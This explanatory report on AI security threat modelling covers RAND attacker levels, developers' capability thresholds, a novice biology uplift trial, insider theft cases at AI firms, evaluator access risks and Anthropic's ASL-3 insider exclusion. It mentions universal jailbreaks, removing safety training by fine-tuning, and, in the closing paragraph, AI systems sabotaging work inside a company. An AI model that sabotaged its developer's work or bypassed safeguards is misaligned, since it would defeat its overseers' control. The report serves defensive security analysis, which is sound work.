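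A company doesn't need the same security level for its weights and its know-how. It might aim for SL4 on the weights and ISL2 on the know-how if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. That could be sensible for ExampleCo, since ISL4 would interfere with ordinary research far more than a guarded server does.

Ranking attackers by budget is less useful for know-how than for weights. The experts judged several vectors feasible even for OC1, including social engineering (tricking staff into giving something away), exposed passwords and former employees. These vectors rely on the defender's mistakes or weak procedures, so the attacker needs little skill. A rival could spend perhaps $200 on dinner with a former ExampleCo researcher and, if the researcher talks, may learn something worth more than anything a ten-person hacking team would have found in a month.

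### Why insiders share a level with crime syndicates

OC3 covers both a team of ten professional hackers with $1 million and no initial access, and an employee, perhaps a senior researcher, who has far less money and hacking skill but already has access. RAND groups them because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, but acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. SL3 includes both sets of measures.

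For this one level, the ranking describes how hard the attacker is to stop. That conflicts with RAND's definition of each level as including all the capacities of the levels below it. An ExampleCo engineer who can export the weights may be unable to write the hacking tools that a lone OC2 professional uses every day. The engineer's advantage is access, which the scale otherwise leaves out.

SL3 groups insiders with crime syndicates. This doesn't matter to a company that adopts every SL3 measure, but it causes trouble when a company uses the levels to decide which attackers to worry about. If ExampleCo concludes that no serious crime syndicate would target it and stops at SL2, it also gives up protection against its own staff, probably without meaning to. RAND says that SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

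Something similar happens if ExampleCo starts on SL3 with the parts its security team knows best. Faster software updates, tighter networks and better scanning for intruders would all hinder the syndicate but do little to stop an engineer with a valid login. The controls that stop the engineer are requiring a second person's approval and using software that doesn't allow bulk copying. ExampleCo could finish most of the SL3 list and still be vulnerable to half of the attackers in OC3.

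The feasibility scores have the same ambiguity, because RAND scored each level by its most capable member. OC3's score for finding an unknown software flaw reflects the professional hackers' ability, and its score for a vector that depends on access may reflect the employee's. The scores may therefore combine abilities that no single OC3 attacker has.

The analyst can repair this by writing down access separately:

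| Attacker | Skill and resources | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Crime syndicate | OC3 | None |
| One of the 60 staff with access | Perhaps OC1 | Can open and export them |
| Administrator at a cloud host | Perhaps OC2 | May control the machines that hold them |
| Intelligence agency | OC4 or OC5 | None, until it recruits or places someone |

The table also makes combinations easier to see, such as an agency that recruits the engineer. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planted job candidates as vectors, which covers that case, but the levels alone don't show it. RAND encourages this kind of adjustment, telling readers to pick the level that fits best and change their defences where their own attacker differs from it.

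### Ranking misusers by skill

Misusers don't have to break into anything, so budgets for hacking operations are of little use in ranking them. AI developers rank them by what they could do unaided. Developers set *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards, and many of these name a kind of person. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* both do this for chemical and biological weapons. Both companies belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the cyber thresholds that its members had in place in January.

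| Developer | Who gets help | What the model would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a known type of chemical or biological weapon |
| Anthropic | "a well-resourced team" | Develop a novel weapon without one of the few hundred leading specialists |
| OpenAI | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
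| OpenAI | "an expert" | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat |
| OpenAI | "small organizations" | Scale up cyberattacks |
| Amazon | "a moderately skilled actor" | Find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Microsoft | a "low-to-medium skilled actor" | Carry out highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks |

Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. Anthropic says it has in mind teams that would be realistic for real-world attackers. In May 2026 it reworded this threshold to better track the threat it was worried about.

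The wording for novices is looser. It specifies their education but not their time or money, and two science graduates with a year and a rented laboratory can do much more than one with a free weekend. It also doesn't specify how many novices have to succeed. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the same wording in an earlier OpenAI policy could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 10,000 people with the right background and a wish to do harm, the number who end up with a weapon could be one or 10,000, depending on the reading.

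Developers also need a baseline for measuring how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed, which could happen if a developer compared each new model only with the previous one.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that the cyber thresholds focus on people with little skill and generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use AI, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its top level also covers a well-resourced expert who gains new strategies against well-defended targets. Focusing on novices makes sense if the main danger is a large increase in the number of capable attackers, but it would miss a model that made experts much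 faster while doing little for novices.

Anthropic's policy ties its advice on protecting the weights to the same thresholds. It recommends that developers guard against opportunistic theft of models that could help make known weapons, and that they adopt security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could help a well-resourced team make novel ones. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow them alone. They also depend on who is left outside any credible international agreement. By RAND's definitions, SL4 would not be enough against a state that made the theft one of its top priorities.

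### A trial with 153 novices

The help an attacker gets from a model is often called *uplift*. It could in principle move an attacker up RAND's scale, because the levels rate how capable an operation is, not who runs it. If one person with an AI system could do what ten experienced professionals do in several months, the operation would count as OC3. AI is less likely to provide the other things that separate the levels, such as legal cover from a government or a job inside the target company.

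The best public test of uplift for novices comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

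Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Together they modelled *reverse genetics*, in which a scientist builds a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants got the goal of each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

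Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and tended to get further through the steps of each task even when they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

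The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They were much worse at the DNA task. They often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner couldn't spot the errors. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is fairly good evidence that these models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they gave no dangerous help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The setup also left out some of what a real attacker must do, such as getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, which made the work easier than a real attempt. Working alone for four hours a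 day made it harder.

The participants also didn't quite match the people described in the thresholds. Nearly a fifth came from the humanities or other non-science fields, and most had not finished a degree. Anthropic's wording covers groups as well as individuals, but the trial had no groups. The participants were even less like the well-resourced team with recent PhDs. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists may get more from AI than novices do, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. If so, uplift could be larger for more skilled attackers, which a trial of beginners can't detect.

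### Why 2025 models don't settle the matter

The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Developers had released newer ones by the time the results came out in February 2026. Trials with people in laboratories take months to run and analyse, so their results will always cover somewhat outdated models.

Age matters here because later systems can fix some of the novices' mistakes, such as wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues point to a newer biology-specific tool that makes far fewer errors in sequence analysis. Users may improve too. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine, and people who have used AI for years might get much more out of the same system. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case.

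Some of the difficulty may last longer. Keeping cells free of contamination is a manual skill, which may be why participants preferred videos. A model can score highly on written biology tests without being able to teach that skill through text. The trial's main lesson is that such scores overstated what novices could do at the bench, so it is risky to assume that better scores since then mean proportionally better help. The reliable way to find out is to repeat the trial with current models, either more participants or easier tasks, and preferably some small teams.

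### State and criminal hackers who use AI

Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles than biological attacks, and attackers already use AI in them. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, testified to a US House subcommittee in June that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents throughout their operations, from scouting a target to moving through its network and taking data out. In autumn 2025, one attacker developed malware that calls a general-purpose model while it runs to write malicious code on demand. Relatively unsophisticated criminals have also used AI to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and have sold it.

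Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies fund, and his testimony summarises other people's threat reports. It is good evidence that attackers use AI, but it doesn't measure how much AI helped them. State hackers could already run OC4 operations, so AI probably lets them run more operations, or cheaper ones. The ransomware sellers are more interesting, because people with their skills would once have needed someone else to write the code. But criminals could already buy ready-made ransomware, and selling it is only part of what an OC3 syndicate does.

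Cheaper attacks also change who gets attacked. Meserole expects small operators in sectors such as water, energy and healthcare to become worthwhile targets as more of the work is automated. Suppose an attack on a small water company has an expected gain of $20,000 but takes $50,000 worth of a skilled hacker's time. A hacker who wants money won't bother. If AI cuts the labour cost to $5,000 and the risk of punishment is small, the same hacker can expect to profit from attacking the same company.

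Some cyber thresholds no longer depend on a human attacker's skill. OpenAI's highest tier covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or that can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might meet this standard. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company was still testing and had not made a final classification. OpenAI also said it would revise its safety framework.

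An attacker with a model like that would need a goal but very little expertise, so skill would no longer separate OC1 from OC3. Money, infrastructure and access to the target would still matter, as would access to the model. Meserole warns that rivals can train imitations on a leading model's answers and publish them without its safeguards, so an attacker might legally get a weaker version. ExampleCo's analyst should therefore record the strongest model each attacker can use, and revise the ranking whenever that changes.

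## Insiders: employees, contractors, hosts and evaluators

An insider is anyone who could misuse, willingly or not, the access an organisation has given them, whether or not it employs them. The administrators at ExampleCo's cloud hosts are insiders even though ExampleCo never chose them, because it gave the hosts access and the hosts passed that access on to them.

The same person can be an insider for one asset and practically an outsider for another. An ExampleCo accountant can see everyone's salary but can't open the weights, while an evaluator may know the model better than most of the staff but never see salary data. The analyst will therefore learn more by listing who can reach each asset than by listing everyone who works with the company.

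Executives are insiders who can also change the safeguards. An AI agent that runs with an employee's permissions has an insider's access. Some companies, including Anthropic, define who counts as an insider in their own policies.

### Five kinds of insider

Insiders cause harm in different ways, and a safeguard against one kind may do nothing about another.

| Kind | What happens | Who intends the harm | What helps |
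|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Misuses access on purpose, alone or for a buyer | The insider | Limits on what one person can do alone |
| Careless | Exposes something by mistake | Nobody | Safer default settings, training |
| Coerced | Misuses access under threat | Whoever makes the threat | A safe way to ask for help |
| Planted | Takes the job in order to misuse the access | The insider and whoever sent them | Checks before hiring |
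| Impersonated | Somebody else uses the insider's identity | The impostor | Logins that are hard to steal |

A bribed employee counts as malicious because they could have refused. In 2022, a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, he gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including critics of their government. Prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars for it (Wall Street Journal, via Mint).

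Careless insiders can save an attacker a lot of work without meaning any harm. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) give the example of a company working for Anthropic that left a folder open to anyone. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in further training of Anthropic's models. Nobody has found evidence that an attacker used it.

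One kind of insider threat can lead to another. An attacker can use a careless employee's leaked password to impersonate them, and someone who took a small bribe is easy to blackmail later. An honest recruit can also turn malicious years after passing the hiring checks. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Journal that the traditional approach verifies a person's identity and then trusts what they do, so it can miss threats that develop over time.

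### Hard cases

A hacker who takes over an employee's account is an outsider with an insider's access. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in July 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and got into some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of the company's code. Background checks on those employees would have made no difference, but tighter limits on what each account could reach would have contained the intruders as well as any disloyal employee.

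Contractors' staff also belong on the list of insiders, whether they help an intruder, make a mistake or have their logins stolen. Each of these makes them a different kind of insider. In April 2026, someone reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor.

A former employee should lose their login on their last day, and after that they are an outsider with respect to the weights. If the company forgets to close the account, they remain an insider for everything the account can access. The company can't take back what someone remembers, so a former researcher remains an insider with respect to know-how for as long as that knowledge is valuable.

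The cloud technician is allowed to open the machine that holds ExampleCo's weights to replace a broken part. The technician has no permission to read the weights, but may be able to do so anyway. Hurel and colleagues list two further dangers from anyone with access to computing infrastructure: *side-channel attacks*, which work out secrets from a machine's physical behaviour, such as its timing or power use, and tampering with the software that serves the model. Reading the weights becomes much harder if ExampleCo uses hardware that keeps them encrypted even while the model runs. The technician can still unplug the machine, and so remains an insider with respect to the model's availability.

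An evaluator with deep access to a model is an insider, though people tend to think of evaluators as part of the defence. Most evaluators probably don't want to steal anything. But if one evaluator tests models for several developers, a spy who recruits one of its employees might gain access to all of those models, and the developers would have to rely on the evaluator's own account of how it screens staff.

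### Insider cases at AI companies

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). Prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account over roughly a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files concerned the hardware and software Google uses to train large models. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him. He later founded his own startup.

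Prosecutors also said that while Ding was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge to make it appear that he was at work. Entry logs record which badge was used but don't identify the person carrying it.

In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stand, although Ding's lawyers said in a motion that the jury had found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven (MLex, *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding must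 also pay about $189,000 in restitution. He was appealing in October, when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Some later news stories still describe the original verdict. The Journal wrote in October that Ding had been convicted of giving the material to China, and Reuters wrote in November of theft on China's behalf. An analyst relying on those stories would record state espionage, but the surviving convictions are for theft by an engineer who was building a business elsewhere. Ding's sentence also matters to the cost-benefit test. Each theft count carried up to ten years, so an estimate based on the maximum would have been far too high. Ding's lawyers argued that his ruined career and the publicity were enough to deter others, but Chhabria found it hard to accept a punishment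 without prison.

The OpenAI case hasn't reached trial. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer there since July 2025, on 9 October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff had found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper on 30 September, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The complaint says Alfozan had no authority to enter that room, although he was an insider in the building. His case illustrates why a threat model should specify which assets an insider can access.

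Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the single charge of illegally intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. In a November filing, prosecutors said his computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, and that he had often been in contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer said he had "no special or covert ties" to that government, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Prosecutors hadn't charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. On 24 November a magistrate judge found too little evidence to hold him and ordered his release on a $1 million bond (Infobae, *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero*, 2026). His trial is set for 20 January 2027 (Constantin,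 *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

According to a court filing reported by Reuters, Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to work out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If so, the tool made it practical for him to search material he already had permission to see, which is a risk for any company with an internal AI assistant. AI agents can also now read through OpenAI's shared code repository, whose size may once have deterred intruders.

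Other cases involve allegations that, as far as the public record described here shows, no court has yet decided. Two are private lawsuits. Elon Musk's company xAI sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, claiming that he had taken confidential files, and OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over similar claims about poached staff. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced a criminal indictment of three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other companies and sending confidential data to places including Iran.

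Ding's files and Alfozan's alleged recordings concern know-how and business plans. No employee has been publicly named in the clearest public case of leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure, with no adversary. That fits Meta's role, since the company hadn't restricted what researchers could do with the files. But the upload itself was probably deliberate, and if an approved researcher did it, that person was a malicious insider who had never worked for Meta.

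### Judging how much access to give an evaluator

Evaluators need access to do their job, so a developer can't deal with this risk just by denying them access. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, drew on three workshops and 39 experts to describe what each kind of access makes possible.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With *black-box* access, they can send prompts and read the answers. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or permission to *fine-tune* the model (train it further on chosen examples). *White-box* access covers everything, including the weights, training data and design documents. More access makes tests more reliable, but it also increases the damage that someone misusing it could do.

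Their access–risk matrix breaks this down by what the evaluator can access. They treat real-world harm done with the model as an outcome of the other risks, so the ratings below leave out that column. A dash means the combination doesn't apply.

| Access to | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
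|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
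| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

*Capability reconstruction* means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one, and *access persistence* means access that continues after its authorised period. "High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means it clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

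Suppose one of ExampleCo's evaluators wants to fine-tune the model to see whether its safety training is easy to remove. The third row rates manipulation, safety bypass and access persistence as high. To address these risks, ExampleCo could let the evaluator train a separate copy that no customer will use, delete the copy afterwards, and have the login expire on a fixed date. The remaining risk is theft, which ExampleCo can limit by running the test on its own machines and blocking exports, while still letting the evaluator get a result.

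Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on workshop discussion, published research and reported incidents, and call them indicative. The ratings cover how much a kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely a given evaluator is to abuse it, so a lone researcher and a firm with strict vetting get the same rating for the same access. The report lists insiders among the main attackers for capability reconstruction and manipulation, but only states and competitors for model theft, although an evaluator's employee who can read the weights is well placed to steal them. The matrix also has no rating for credential compromise through connected tools, which looks like a mistake, because an earlier table in the report lists login tokens as part of that access and credential compromise as a risk.

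Refusing access also has drawbacks. Testers who see only a model's answers may misjudge why it behaves as it does, because they know too little about its design. Hurel and colleagues found no shared standard for how much access is enough, and some companies give outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. A developer that cites insider risk to keep evaluators out may be right about the risk, but it also avoids their scrutiny.

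### How common is insider harm?

Known cases show that insiders at AI companies do steal, and that they can use ordinary methods, such as copying files to a personal account, as Ding did. The cases also give a minimum number of incidents. Estimating a rate from them is much harder, because nobody knows how many incidents went undetected or were handled quietly by companies.

As a made-up example, suppose the leading developers had 10,000 insiders between them, and the public record showed two malicious ones in four years. That is two in 40,000 person-years, or one in 20,000 a year. At that rate, ExampleCo, with 900 staff, would expect a case about every 22 years. But if only one case in ten becomes public, the same record would imply a case at ExampleCo about every two years.

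Some evidence suggests that detection is poor. Ding copied files for about a year. OpenAI believes that someone installed the recorder around 28 September, two days before staff found it, but prosecutors say they have recordings of meetings or conversations from throughout September. If the prosecutors are right, earlier recording went unnoticed. Neither case gives a detection rate, because both were eventually detected.

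Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the Journal, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He may be right, but he gave no data, and the real number could be much lower or higher.

The record also can't show which kind of insider is most common, because careless people rarely end up in court and coerced employees have good reason to stay silent. Nor can it show what share of insider thieves come from a particular country, because the share among known cases depends partly on whom investigators chose to look at. Few people can reach the weights, and the public cases involving them are too few to estimate any rate. An analyst is better off asking what one of the 60 could do before anyone noticed, which ExampleCo can find out by testing.

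### What an insider-risk programme costs

An insider-risk programme combines checks before hiring, training, limits on access, monitoring and a proper exit procedure. Training costs the least. According to the Journal's report, OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case a cleaner is compromised. One training scenario involves a parent who starts a friendly conversation at a playground and turns out to be a spy. Such training should help against outsiders who recruit staff, but it does little about an employee who has already decided to steal.

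Limits on access are a greater burden because they slow research. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture, partly because it attracts people and helps ideas spread. In August 2026 a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, Reuters reported. Five people familiar with the company said staff had raised concerns about security even before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some had concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

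The staff time needed for approvals depends heavily on which actions require them. If each of ExampleCo's 60 people with access used the weights five times a day, and a colleague spent ten minutes approving each use, the checks would take 50 hours a day, the work of more than six full-time staff. If only exports needed approval, and there were ten a day, the checks would take under two hours. Requiring approval only for exports would still stop most of what a thief would want to do, provided that everyday tools don't also allow bulk copying.

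### Suspicion of foreign staff and dissenters

A programme to find spies may end up targeting foreigners. Trump administration officials have called AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals a national security vulnerability, but those companies depend on foreign researchers, many of them Chinese. A similar problem arose under the China Initiative, a US government programme that ran from 2018 to 2022 to protect American laboratories and businesses from economic espionage. *Convictions reversed for US chemical engineer accused of hiding China ties* (Gilbert, 2022) describes a string of failed prosecutions of academics under the initiative. In the case it reports, a judge overturned three of the four convictions of Feng Tao, a professor in Kansas, leaving only one, for failing to disclose a post at a Chinese university.

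Ding's lawyers made a related complaint, telling the jury that Google and prosecutors were turning company rules into criminal laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury and the judge rejected that argument as it applied to the thefts. The judge also rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

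A good insider-threat programme doesn't need to know where anyone was born. The warning signs in Ding's case were bulk copying to a personal account, undisclosed outside roles and use of his badge while he was abroad. The complaint against Alfozan relies partly on camera footage that placed him near a room he had no reason to enter. Rules based on such signs would apply equally to everyone, including a citizen who takes files to a domestic rival, as companies allege in the suits over poached staff. A programme that concentrates on nationality would miss that person.

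Nationality can still matter to coercion, because a government can more easily threaten someone whose parents live under its rule. But that person is a potential victim, and the company needs them to report any threat early. They are unlikely to do so if they expect to lose their job or visa for it. A promise of help from someone outside the employee's line of management is probably more useful here than closer surveillance.

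Access logs look much the same whether an employee is gathering documents to sell or to show the board that a safety test was rushed. Staff who expect the security team to treat them as leakers may keep quiet, and the company then loses some of its best information about its own weaknesses. For example, OpenAI employees complained for years that sensitive information was too widely available. In 2023 one researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote an internal memo about how China could infiltrate the company and shared it with some board members.

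Monitoring what people copy and export discourages dissent less than monitoring what they write to colleagues, and it detects theft more directly. ExampleCo could give its staff a list of the actions that trigger an inquiry, such as bulk copying or a login from an unexpected country, and state that taking a safety concern to the board is not one of them. Someone would still have to check that the security team followed the list.

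## Leaving an attacker out on purpose

ExampleCo can't afford to stop everyone on its list of attackers, so its analyst has to leave some out. An *excluded* attacker is one the analyst deliberately left outside the defence's scope, while an *omitted* attacker is one nobody thought of. Both may get in through the same gap, but people can object to an exclusion or arrange other protection before anything goes wrong.

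Anthropic uses safety classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, listed manual vetting of users the company had exempted from these classifiers. Those users are excluded attackers because Anthropic considered that one of them might be malicious, vetted them, and accepted the remaining risk.

The classifiers were not running at all on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had that access and generated about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without any screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company had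 not noticed the gap earlier, so its threat model had left out these contractors as possible attackers. The omission also distorted the rest of the assessment, and in August Anthropic had to raise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to "low", from "very low but not negligible" in February.

It is sometimes hard to tell a deliberate exclusion from an omission. Suppose ExampleCo's analyst never lists the technicians at the cloud hosts, and after a theft explains that everyone understood the hosts to be trusted. Without a dated record, nobody can check that explanation, so it is safer to call the gap an omission. Or suppose the analyst writes "insiders are out of scope" while thinking only of the 60 employees with access to the weights. Read literally, the phrase also excludes the hosts' technicians, even though the analyst never considered them.

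### What an honest exclusion states

When a threat model excludes an attacker, readers need to know who is left out, why, who carries the risk, and when someone will review the decision. ExampleCo's entry for foreign states might look like this.

| Part | ExampleCo's entry | Problem with a vaguer entry |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Operations that a major state treats as a top priority (RAND's OC5) | "Advanced attackers" could mean anyone who succeeds |
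| Why | Stopping them would require cutting the model off from customers | "Unrealistic" could mean unlikely or merely expensive |
| Who carries the risk | Anyone the state could harm with the model; ExampleCo has told the government | Readers may assume that only ExampleCo would lose |
| When | Every January, and before releasing a stronger model | The reason can stop being true without anyone noticing |

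The reason for leaving an attacker out matters because different reasons fail under different conditions. "This attacker would gain nothing from our model" fails when the model improves. "We couldn't stop them anyway" fails when better defences become available, and "the police will deal with them" fails if the police never agreed to take that on.

Companies have the most reason to skip the third part. A jeweller who buys a cheap safe mostly risks their own stock. But if ExampleCo leaves a state out of its threat model and that state steals the weights, the victims may be people in another country who have never heard of ExampleCo. The company has accepted a risk on their behalf, so it should at least tell somebody who represents them.

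### The design basis threat

Nuclear security has a formal way to leave attackers out on purpose. A national authority uses intelligence about real adversaries to write a *design basis threat*, which describes the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. The operator plans its fences, guards and procedures around that description, and inspectors test the site against it. The state takes responsibility for any threat worse than the one described.

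The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the design basis threat for power plants. The public version describes well-trained attackers willing to kill and die, who may have vehicle bombs and help from someone inside the plant. It also covers cyberattacks and insiders acting without outside help. The exact numbers and weapons are secret. At least every three years, a mock attack force tries to get past each plant's guards.

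The commission's rules have also explicitly excluded attacks by enemies of the United States since 1967. Operators do not have to protect a plant against them, on the grounds that defending the country is the government's job. The question came up when an opponent of a planned reactor in Florida raised the possibility of an attack from Cuba. In 2007 the commission applied similar reasoning to aircraft, leaving them out of the design basis threat because other federal agencies work to prevent hijackings and guard the airspace.

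Under this arrangement, the authority may still be tempted to define the threat as whatever the industry can afford to defeat. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the commission's process because staff had dropped some weapons from a proposed update after the industry objected, which made it look as though cost had shaped the description of the attackers. The state may also fail to arrive in time to stop the attackers that the industry isn't required to defeat.

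An AI developer that excludes states often uses similar reasoning, since no company can be expected to beat a foreign intelligence service alone. But ExampleCo chooses its own exclusions, whereas a nuclear operator doesn't, and the nuclear operator knows who has agreed to deal with the attackers it leaves out. Even if ExampleCo tells the government about its exclusions, the government won't necessarily guard the weights. The nuclear rules also keep insiders in scope, while the best-documented exclusion in AI mainly concerns insiders.

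### Anthropic's exclusion of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 under new protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had designed them for models that crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds develop weapons, and it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 did. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, ASL-3 meant being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

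Anthropic listed who that covered: hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, "internal employees", and state programmes using broad, untargeted methods. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm these attackers could already do.

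A footnote attached to "internal employees" narrowed the promise further. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic rewrote it.

| | Anthropic, March 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the controls would do | "mitigate most insider risk" | "mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Who was out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
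| Meaning of "basic" | Term not used | No persistent or time-limited access to systems that process the weights |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined | Has persistent access to those systems, or can request time-limited access |

In the new footnote, "sophisticated" describes access, not skill. An engineer who has never hacked anything counts as sophisticated if they can ask for an hour on the right machine. If ExampleCo adopted this wording, its promise would still cover most of the 840 employees who can't open the weights, but none of the 60 who can. RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, is meant to protect against people like those 60.

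Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. For weapons, the main danger was that large numbers of people would get access to a model without safeguards. A *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards, was more likely to cause that than theft, and the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, the danger was that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't generally require anyone to steal weights.

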